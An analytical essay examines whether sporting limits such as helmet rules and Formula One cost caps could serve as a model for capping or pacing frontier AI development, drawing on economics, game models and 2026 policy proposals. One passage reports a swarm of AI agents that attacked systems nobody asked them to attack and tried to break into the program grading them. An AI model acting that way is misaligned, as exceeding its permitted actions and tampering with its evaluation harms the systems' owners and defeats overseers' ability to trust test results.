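# Where the sports analogy fails for capping AI capability competition

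## How does sport cap a technology race, and what would a cap on AI limit?

Most sports that depend on equipment restrict it by rule. Golf has rules about balls, cycling about frames, and motor racing about nearly every part of the car. The rules keep out technology that competitors could build and would use, for reasons that include safety, cost and the wish for a close contest. Formula One probably has the most elaborate set. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) is its governing body, which means it writes the rules, admits competitors and punishes breaches. Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) explains that the FIA sets the technical standards for cars and tracks and decides how much each team can spend. The cars reach around 230 miles per hour, but a car designed only for speed could go faster.

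In 2026 people in the AI industry began asking for the means to restrain their own race. One such restraint would be a capability cap, an agreed or imposed limit on how capable AI models may become or how fast they may improve. It would apply to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable AI models. These companies depend on compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI models, which engineers often count in chip-hours. A developer uses some of its compute to serve customers, some to make models safer, and some for capabilities research, which makes models more capable. A cap would have to limit capabilities research, directly or indirectly.

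Whether sport's methods could do that depends on why they work in sport, and the best-known account of that comes from ice hockey.

### The helmet argument

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick. Few professional players wore helmets then, and his injury did not change that. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed why in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), drawing on a *Newsweek* report. The magazine's explanations included vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that a helmet made a player less effective. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not. Another player called it foolish to go without a helmet and admitted that he did so because the others did. "If the league made us do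 it, though, we'd all wear them," he said, and he thought nobody would mind.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005), written after Schelling won the Nobel Prize, explains how competition leads hockey players to go without helmets. A player who takes his helmet off may see and hear a little better, or intimidate opponents more, which improves his team's chances but raises his own risk of injury. If he cares more about winning, he goes without the helmet. Opponents then do the same, so the advantage disappears and everyone is left with the extra risk. The columnist reports that players who skate bareheaded almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. The column cites no ballot, though the player in *Newsweek* plainly held a similar view. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory only in 1979, and then only for players new to the league.

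Schelling treated the case as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does best by not holding back, whatever the others do, but benefits when more of the others hold back. He used *k* for the size of the smallest coalition worth forming, meaning the smallest number of players who do better by all holding back than they would if nobody did. Those who stay outside the coalition do better still, and in some versions of the model their advantage grows as the coalition grows. Sometimes no coalition is worth forming. Schelling wrote that if enough whaling ships hunt without limit, the ships that restrain themselves gain nothing, however many they are. He also noted that discipline usually depends on whether a monitor can see each individual's choice or only the total.

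*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) extends the argument beyond sport. The economist Robert Frank poses two imaginary choices. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday when others get six rather than two weeks when others get one. Housing is therefore a positional good, meaning that people judge it mainly by comparison, while holiday time is much less so. As a result, people buy too much house and take too little leisure. Frank finds the same structure in a military arms race, because a country has more to fear from falling behind in weapons than in domestic consumption. If comparison mattered equally for both kinds of spending, he argues, there would be no arms race.

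The mechanism is called a positional externality, which Frank (2008) illustrates with clothes in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*. When some job candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the side effect is that the others look worse without having changed anything. His sporting example, quoted in a critical article on Mises Wire, is from American football. Linemen compete for places on size and strength, so each has a reason to take steroids, but if they all do, the ranking hardly changes and the same men get the jobs.

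A place in the team is a positional prize, a reward that depends only on rank, so one competitor's gain is another's loss. The helmet argument applies fully only to such prizes. The 2005 column concedes that individual choice is remarkably efficient where reward depends mainly on absolute performance. AI companies compete for rank, but some of what they hope to produce, such as a cure for a disease, has absolute value, meaning that its worth does not depend on how anyone else performs. A rule that delayed a cure would cause a loss that a helmet rule does not.

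### Four kinds of limit

Sporting rules can act on what goes into a machine, on the machine itself, on what it achieves, or on how quickly it changes.

Limits on inputs restrict the resources a competitor may use. Examples include the FIA's cost cap, which limits what a team may spend on performance in a given period, and restrictions on testing time. The AI counterpart would be a limit on the compute a developer may devote to capabilities research.

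Design limits determine which equipment may compete. Formula One banned electronic driver aids in 1994, partly for safety and partly because they left the driver with less to do. The strictest design limit is homologation, in which officials approve a design and the team may use only that design. An AI equivalent would require developers to get approval for each model before releasing it or putting it to work.

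Performance limits cap the result without restricting how it is achieved. Golf's governing bodies reject any ball that flies beyond a set distance when a machine strikes it under standard conditions. The equivalent for AI would be a maximum score that a model may reach on agreed capability tests.

Limits on the rate of change let equipment improve, but only at intervals. In 2022, Formula One stopped manufacturers from developing their engines for more performance, then let them start afresh when new engine rules arrived in 2026. Under a comparable rule, an AI developer would face a waiting period before it could use a new model to develop that model's successors.

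Versions of all four have already been proposed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published through the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, contains a set of tentative proposals. Its input limit would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. Government tests of capability would show whether the shares needed adjusting. A separate proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training.

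That last rule shows that the categories overlap, because it works by delay but also caps the capability of the models that do AI research, which is how Lifland and colleagues present it. Their preferred arrangement has no close parallel in sport. Independent assessors would estimate the danger that each company's work poses, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A golf official can measure how far a ball went, but these assessors would have to judge what a model might do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Lifland and colleagues warn that the subjectivity of such judgements leaves the arrangement vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

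### Why the question became live in 2026

The worry behind these proposals is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for the end point, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says the company had not reached it. But by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In one recurring test, which involves making a small training program run faster, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude averaged about threefold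 in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026.

Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had written that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, and Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from inside Anthropic. But there is a case for some control over the pace even if AI only helps human researchers rather than recursively improving itself, because it could still advance faster than legislators, regulators or security teams can respond.

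In late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need the option to gain time, but each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

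*Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools and named no limit or date, which may help explain why the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, all signed it despite working for rivals. In a personal comment beneath the text, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give much-needed time but that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The hockey player told *Newsweek* nearly the same thing. A later copy carries 1,386 signatures and a comment from Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the company. He wrote that the idea works only if governments carry it out internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

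Amodei (2026) went further in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

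His plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside inspectors ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
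3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Within days, the leaders of some other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). A November sequel gave the first number. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes its main offer: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the offer extremely small.

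### Pacing and pausing

Amodei and Häggström disagree partly about the size of a limit, but also about its purpose. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is built without stopping development, whereas a pause stops development, at least for a time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would probably be a blunder, because a country that halts may have to resume later from a worse position. He describes pacing as the ability to choose a speed, going faster when security and public institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not.

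Leicht also separates pacing from safety regulation. A legislator could demand strict safety tests without caring how fast models improve, or oppose such tests and still want progress slow enough for defenders to adapt. He suggests that even people who favour rapid development have a reason to accept pacing, since a frightened government without a better instrument would use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models outright. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing would consist of, and offers three types that he would combine in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates hold development back until a model meets a standard, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. These roughly match sport's limits on inputs, designs and the rate of change. His list doesn't include a fixed ceiling on performance,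 like golf's limit on the ball. Such a ceiling would fit poorly with pacing, which is meant to let capability keep rising.

Pacing and pausing overlap more than either camp suggests. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as control over when AI above a given capability appears, and their first option is a temporary pause until rules are ready that would let training resume. In December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Amodei, whom he quotes, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland expects to need many years, far longer than the American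 lead over China would last.

### What sporting limits rest on

Hardly anyone in this debate argues from sport. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Leicht writes of speed limits and highway police, and Häggström of a car in fog near the Grand Canyon. Chatham House uses Formula One as a model, but for financial regulators. The clearest exception is the technology columnist M.G. Siegler. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding models back, to a yellow flag. As he describes it, drivers under a yellow flag slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He called the analogy imperfect, above all because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. He doesn't mention that the cars bunch up behind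 the safety car, so the leader keeps first place but loses the gap. An AI company or country with a lead would quickly notice that drawback.

The comparison between AI and sport is mostly implicit, in words such as "race" and "pace". Testing it means asking what makes a limit in sport enforceable. There are four conditions, and the helmet story depends on all four, though none is stated.

1. *A monopoly governing body.* The player in *Newsweek* wanted the league to make him do it, which presupposes a league that he could not easily leave. Even hockey met this condition imperfectly, since a rival league competed for players through most of the 1970s. For AI one has to ask whether any body exists, or could exist, that every frontier developer must obey.
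2. *A prize that consists only of rank.* If everyone puts on a helmet, the standings stay as they were and nobody has given up anything that the contest was for. A cap on AI might instead hold back things of absolute value, and a developer or a government would then have an honest reason to resist it.
3. *Performance that is easy to observe.* A referee can see a bare head from across the rink. Spending is harder to see, in sport as elsewhere, and an AI company's most capable model may be one that no outsider has ever used.
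4. *No rival states among the competitors.* Boston and Montreal play in the same league from different countries, and neither country's security hangs on the score. Governments do meddle in sport, as state doping programmes have shown, but they can afford to lose. The United States and China may not believe that they can afford to lose at AI, and Schelling's whalers show what a few unrestrained ships can do to everybody else's restraint.

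## Does a cap cost AI developers something it does not cost athletes?

If the FIA made every Formula One car five seconds a lap slower, someone would still win the championship, and the drivers would probably finish the season in much the same order. A racing team values speed because it wants to be faster than the other teams. When all of them give up the same amount, none of them loses much, which is why sport can have so many limits.

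AI companies, like racing teams, want to beat their rivals. If a cap delayed every frontier developer's next model by a year, the companies would stay in the same order, but anyone who needed what the new models could do would wait a year longer. A cap on AI therefore delays benefits to people outside the competition, which a cap on racing cars hardly does. Whether that delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm the cap prevents.

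### Rules that forbid the quick way

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of why people accept pointless restrictions in games. He set out his definition of a game in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) and developed it in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules permit some means of reaching that goal but forbid more efficient ones, and the players accept these rules just so that the activity can take place. In a shorter version that he admitted was only roughly accurate, Suits called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

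Suits pointed out that shooting a boxer is a very effective way to keep him on the canvas for a count of ten, but nobody wins a boxing match that way. A runner could finish sooner by cutting across the infield, and she stays on the track only because a rule requires it. Suits thought that in ordinary life, the mere existence of a rule is the worst possible reason for avoiding anything.

He made the point with two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C because there is a good concert at C. He learns that a rule forbids him to take the quickest way, through B, even though B isn't dangerous, so he starts a petition to revoke the rule. Jones, who is also on his way to C, refuses to sign. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there without going through B and before a man named Robinson does.

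An AI developer is mostly in Smith's position. It wants the more capable model for what the model can do, so a rule that delays the model is simply a loss unless the faster route is dangerous. Outside games, Suits wrote, people normally justify a prohibition by the bad consequences of what it forbids. His example was nuclear weapons, which win battles more efficiently than conventional ones but which nations had still ruled out because of their other effects. The case for a capability cap has to be of this kind, because nobody can defend a cap by saying that there would be no game without it, as they can defend football's rule against handling the ball.

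Sport also has some rules of this kind, such as the helmet rule, so the distinction does not neatly separate sport from everything else. Suits's definition has also met objections. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, discusses one from the game scholar Jesper Juul, who observed that a race could always allow runners to cut across the infield. Mitchell answers that this would be a different, shorter race with its own prohibitions, perhaps against bicycles or bear traps. His answer helps to separate sport from AI. Dropping a rule creates a slightly different sport, which its players may like more or less, whereas escaping a limit lets an AI developer reach the same goal sooner.

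### A champion needs someone to beat

Athletes also have reason to accept restraint because they need their opponents. Neale (1964), in *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports*, called this the "Louis-Schmelling [sic] paradox", after the heavyweight boxers Joe Louis and Max Schmeling. Most firms would be glad to lose their competitors, but a boxing champion with no challengers has no fight to sell. Rascher and Schwarz write in *Competitive Balance in Sports* that Coca-Cola may wish Pepsi would disappear, but the New York Yankees baseball team makes more money when its opponent is good.

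It is less clear how good the opponent has to be. Humphreys and Zhou (2014), in *The Louis-Schmelling Paradox and the League Standing Effect Reconsidered*, tested Neale's idea on attendance at Major League Baseball games from 2006 to 2010. The figures did not fit the view that spectators pay for suspense, which predicts the highest attendance when either side might win. Spectators seemed to want the home team to win, and an unexpected defeat hurt them more than an unexpected victory pleased them. Frequent changes in the league standings did not raise attendance either. Rascher and Schwarz cite other studies in which closer contests did raise attendance and television audiences, and conclude that the answer is "it depends".

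The strong version of Neale's claim, that a champion needs an opponent of similar ability, is doubtful, but the weaker version, that he needs an opponent at all, is hard to dispute. Budzinski and Feddersen (2022), in *Should Organizing Premier-Level European Football Be a Monopoly?*, note that a club that became the only competitor in its league would ruin its own business. They use this to explain why clubs have to agree on rules, a fixture list and somebody to enforce both.

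AI developers do not depend on their rivals for income the way sports teams do. If every other frontier developer closed tomorrow, the survivor would still have a product to sell and probably more customers, though it would lose the ideas it picks up from competitors, which can be valuable. A racing team that wins everything has some reason to accept a rule that helps the others catch up, because it shares in the sport's income, which could fall if the public got bored. An AI company that is well ahead has no comparable reason to accept such a rule, and would want to know what harm it prevented.

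### What the developers hope to gain

Amodei's hopes for AI are largely medical. He began as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls moving to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. In the September essay that called for a slowdown, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. He added that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

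In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects still more from sufficiently advanced AI, including cures for all diseases, therapies that would restore old people to youthful vigour, and protection against other threats to human survival. These are forecasts, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI. But even much smaller benefits would distinguish AI from sport, because a person who recovers from cancer is no less well when a rival company's model finds a better drug for someone else.

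Other rewards in AI depend on rank. When two companies compete for the same customers, one company's market share comes out of the other's. Military strength also depends on rank, as in Frank's arms race. American officials often argue from rank. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the White House's plan for AI, according to which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. They also quote Senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that if America fell behind on AI it would fall behind "everywhere: economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Schumer's list mixes rewards that depend on rank with rewards that don't. A country becomes less safe when its army falls behind, but it can still use most of the medicines that foreigners invent if its scientists do.

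### A model with two competitors

A small model, devised here as an illustration and with arbitrary numbers, keeps the two sorts of reward apart. Two competitors each decide whether to race or to hold back. Let x be 1 if a competitor races and 0 if it holds back, and let y stand for its rival's choice in the same way. The competitor's payoff is

a·x + b·(x − y) − c·x − h·(x + y)

Here a is the value of what racing produces, apart from any gain in position. A competitor that races while its rival holds back gains b in position, and the rival loses the same amount. The private loss from racing is c, such as the money spent or the racer's own injuries. Each competitor that races also inflicts a harm h on both competitors.

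Switching from holding back to racing changes a competitor's own payoff by a + b − c − h, whatever its rival does. Racing is therefore always the better choice when a + b exceeds c + h. If both race, the positional terms cancel and each gets a − c − 2h, compared with 0 if both hold back. So both prefer a cap (a rule that makes both hold back) when c + 2h exceeds a.

The table gives the payoffs for sport, where a is 0, and for two versions of AI, where a is 5. b is 4 and c is 1 in all three cases.

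| Case | Both hold back | Both race | One races: payoff to the racer | One races: payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport (a = 0, h = 1) | 0 each | −3 each | 2 | −5 |
| AI, smaller shared harm (a = 5, h = 1) | 0 each | 2 each | 7 | −5 |
| AI, larger shared harm (a = 5, h = 3) | 0 each | −2 each | 5 | −7 |

In the sporting case, an athlete does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing brings 2 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −3 instead of −5 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up at −3, so a league that stopped them would leave each better off by 3. With a at 0, a cap makes the athletes jointly better off for any positive values of c and h, because they lose nothing that would offset the gain.

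When the shared harm, h, is 1, both AI companies race and each ends with 2. A cap would take that gain away, so both would be right to oppose it. When h is 3, each company ends with −2 and would do better under a cap. Both companies are better off with a cap whenever h is above 2.

The companies race in both AI cases, so an outside observer cannot tell from the intensity of the competition whether a cap would leave them better off. The positional gain gives them more reason to race, but it cancels out when everyone racing is compared with nobody racing. Amodei relies on the same cancellation when he writes that developers could pace themselves together without giving up commercial advantage. A company that holds back alone does lose position, and he says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a good part of its lead.

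### The dispute over the harm

Most people who argue about a cap see the shared harm as a risk, so h is a probability multiplied by the size of a loss. Suppose two people agree that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 30 for each company, in the table's units, and differ only over how much one company's racing adds to the chance of it. A cap does more harm than good if the increase is 3%, which makes h 0.9, but is worth having if it is 10%, which makes h 3. The dividing line is just under 7%. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster to within a few percentage points, so people who share most of their assumptions may still disagree about the cap.

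Their actual disagreements are wider than that. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of the people using it. Arbel and Tokson themselves think that building AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to make it safe, would amount to "collective suicide with extra steps". Amodei's position is between these two. He opposes a halt because he expects great benefits, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that powerful AI could be made safe. In terms of the model, he gives a high value to a and thinks that developers can lower h with care and time.

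Some of the dispute is about whose losses count. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, argues that AI threatens the eight billion people now alive, not the 10²³ possible future lives cited in some arguments for caution. On that view, one has to weigh the danger against the benefits to the billions of living people whom AI might save or help. A reader who thinks a catastrophe would also prevent every later generation from existing will consider the harm so great that no plausible benefit from moving faster could match it.

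The model also leaves out everyone except the two competitors, which matters much less in hockey than in AI. A player without a helmet risks his own head. If AI companies raced, patients would receive much of the benefit and the public would bear much of the harm. In the case where each company gains 2 from mutual racing, a cap would be worth having if racing left everybody else worse off by more than the companies' combined gain of 4, even though neither company wanted a cap. Conversely, two companies might welcome a cap that saved them money but delayed treatments for patients. The hockey players' wish for a helmet rule was good evidence that the rule would benefit them, and they were nearly all the people it affected. AI companies' wishes are weaker evidence of what a cap would do for the public.

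### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of the danger of an AI race, in which *n* teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

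In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity is therefore the positional part of the model.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is enmity. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. Balancing the gain against the loss, teams settle at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. If μ = 1 and enmity is at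 its maximum, two teams settle at a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

With the same μ and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster for two teams rises from one half to two thirds if each can see the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival then cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Openness may therefore fail to calm the race, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

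"Racing to the Precipice" recommends reducing enmity between AI teams and, in most situations, the number of teams, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A sports promoter would want neither, because Neale's champion needs rivals to earn a living, and a league whose clubs did not care who won would draw few spectators.

Absolute value also has a different effect in their model. When *e* is below 1, a team gains something from a rival's success, which makes it more careful. In the two-competitor model above, absolute value is a reason to race, because a competitor receives *a* only if it races. Both effects can occur in AI. A government that expects to be able to buy a foreign company's cancer drug has less reason to hurry its own companies, but only the seller earns income from the drug. The more widely the benefits spread, the less absolute value encourages haste.

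*Racing to the Precipice* cannot settle what would be lost under a cap, however, because its model gives speed no value in itself. In the model, a team that takes every precaution risks only its place in the race, and the world is no worse off if safe AI arrives later. In this respect, the teams are more like athletes than like a company trying to cure a disease.

### Is AI a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson reject the word "race" for AI competition. They argue that the contest to put a man on the Moon ended when somebody got there, but AI has no comparable point at which a country or company will have won. A leader can only stay ahead for a while, unless it conquers its competitor or permanently cripples it.

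Arbel and Tokson also think that leads in AI are brief, because knowledge spreads. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had done this to its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that market share lasts, since users can switch between models according to price and convenience and the top places change hands monthly.

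They accept that some technological leads survive for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but attribute this to factories and tacit skill that are hard to copy. Their case is weakest on recursive self-improvement, which could let a lead compound. They doubt a lead would compound for long, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

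If they are right, b is small. That weakens the argument that no company or country can risk slowing down, but it does not remove the problem that a cap is meant to solve. If b is 0 in the case with the larger shared harm, the absolute value of racing, 5, still exceeds the 4 that a company loses through its private cost and its own contribution to the harm, so both companies race and end up at −2, as before. Two factories that pollute the same lake can be in this position without competing for anything.

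If followers copy what leaks from the leader, a leader that slows down also slows them. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and describes this as a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. But a company that slows down for this reason bears the whole loss itself and shares the benefit with everyone, so it is likely to slow by less than would be best for all of them.

Arbel and Tokson also object to the race metaphor's effects on policy. Governments that believe they are in a race invest accordingly, each sees the other's investment as a threat, and the belief comes true. Regulation then looks like a handicap. Arbel and Tokson worry most about safety, because a race rewards speed over caution and gives developers an excuse to neglect precautions. They would prefer to treat AI like medicines or cars, weighing costs against benefits, which they say would bring options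 such as measured pacing back into consideration. Their objection does not apply to sport, where the race is real and exists because people agreed to hold it.

### What sport also gives up, and what AI only postpones

Setting a to exactly 0 for sport would be too simple, because spectators value good play as well as a close result. Rascher and Schwarz cite research on baseball in which having too many leagues spread talent thinly and lowered both the quality of play and demand. Manufacturers have long said that racing teaches them things they can use in road cars, and hybrid engines are a common example. A driver's life also has absolute value, although this usually counts in favour of a limit, since slower cars tend to be safer.

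Still, these stakes would have to be large to change the result, because a cap leaves both competitors better off as long as a is below 3 and the other sporting numbers stay the same. A manufacturer can also develop hybrid engines outside Formula One if the rules forbid them on the track. An AI developer has no such separation, because the training run that puts it ahead also produces the model that might help to find a drug. Under a cap, it would still keep the models it already has. Lifland and colleagues' proposed limit on compute, for example, would leave 70% of compute for serving customers, so a cap of that sort would prevent the gains from better models but not the present uses of AI.

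Supporters of pacing also reply that they want to delay the benefits rather than give them up. On this view, treating a cap as the loss of all 5 units of absolute value exaggerates the loss.

The model can allow for this. Suppose both companies race after a delay that reduces the absolute value by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5. With the smaller shared harm, where a permanent cap was a mistake, the delay is worthwhile if it lets people cut that harm by more than a quarter. With the larger harm, a cut of just over a twelfth is enough. If nobody uses the time to make AI safer, each company loses half a unit for no benefit. Pacing is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent cap, if the extra time does reduce the danger. Amodei acknowledges in another essay that regulation can directly reduce a product's benefits as well as its harms.

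More than 150,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that better medicine might one day cure. If a cap delays a treatment by a year, the people who die of the disease during that year will never benefit from it. Amodei's father was in that position, but Amodei still asks for a slowdown to lower the risk of a disaster that would also kill people. An athlete who accepts a slower car or a heavier helmet does not have to weigh deaths from delay against deaths from a disaster.

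## Who could make a limit binding on AI developers?

Even if the leading AI companies decided that a cap was worth the delay, each would still want to know who could make the others obey it. In Formula One, the FIA can enforce its limits because teams must apply to enter the championship and, by entering, accept the FIA's rules, inspectors and judges. In 2007 the FIA fined McLaren $100 million and excluded the team from that year's constructors' championship for obtaining confidential technical documents from Ferrari. McLaren returned the next season because no other series offered anything comparable.

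The FIA can enforce its rules without police or prisons because sponsors, manufacturers and spectators care far more about Formula One than about any other championship, and no team can enter it without the FIA's consent. A team also needs the consent of the company that holds the commercial rights. The FIA approved the American team Andretti in October 2023, but the rights holder rejected it three months later. A revised bid under General Motors' Cadillac name began racing only in 2026.

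Nobody in AI holds a position comparable to that of a sports governing body, which can expel a competitor from its championship. A company becomes a frontier developer by hiring researchers and paying for compute, and its customers pay it directly.

### How strong is a sporting monopoly?

Even the FIA can be forced to drop a spending limit if enough Formula One teams oppose it. In 2009 it planned a voluntary budget cap of £40 million, with more technical freedom for the teams that accepted it. Eight of the ten teams announced that they would start their own championship. Within a week the FIA had dropped the plan, and its president, Max Mosley, had agreed not to seek another term. A compulsory cost cap arrived only in 2021, after the teams had agreed to it. A governing body can punish one team far more easily than eight, and AI has perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a regulator could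 easily face opposition from most of them at once.

Swimming offers a more recent case. The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, let athletes use drugs that ordinary sport forbids. *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026) reports that every competitor would earn money, which is more than most elite swimmers can expect from an ordinary meet. World Aquatics, swimming's governing body, had adopted a rule in 2025 allowing it to bar anyone who took part in such an event from its own competitions. The organisers of the Games sued World Aquatics and others for $800 million, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the suit in November 2025.

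The threat of exclusion did not keep everyone away. The American Olympic swimmer Hunter Armstrong competed in the Enhanced Games without taking drugs. Afterwards he said that eight members of the national team, some of them world champions or Olympic gold medallists, had asked how to enter the next Enhanced Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). They may not enter, and Armstrong has an interest in making the event sound popular. But exclusion deters swimmers who still hope for an Olympic medal much more than those who would rather be paid, and his account fits that pattern.

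A swimmer who leaves regulated competition gives something up, but an AI company that refused to join a voluntary limit would keep its product and its customers. It would probably also gain customers while the others held back, as Schelling's unrestrained whalers gain from the restraint of others.

### What the law lets a league do

Sporting bodies can also restrain their members only as far as competition law allows, because a league is a group of competitors making agreements with one another. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These normally include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

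In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a restriction by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college sport, on the number of football games its members could show on television. The restriction limited output and in effect fixed prices, but the Court did not condemn it automatically, because sport cannot exist without some restraints. Two colleges cannot play football unless they agree on the size of the field, the number of players and how much violence to allow. The Court still struck down the television plan under the rule of reason, because the sport did not need it.

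Leagues nevertheless relied on the decision for decades, until two later cases narrowed it. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), a hat manufacturer had lost its licence when the National Football League's teams jointly gave Reebok the exclusive right to make their hats. The league argued that its teams formed a single business, which cannot conspire with itself. All nine justices disagreed. They observed that a nut and a bolt work only together, but an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers still has to satisfy antitrust law.

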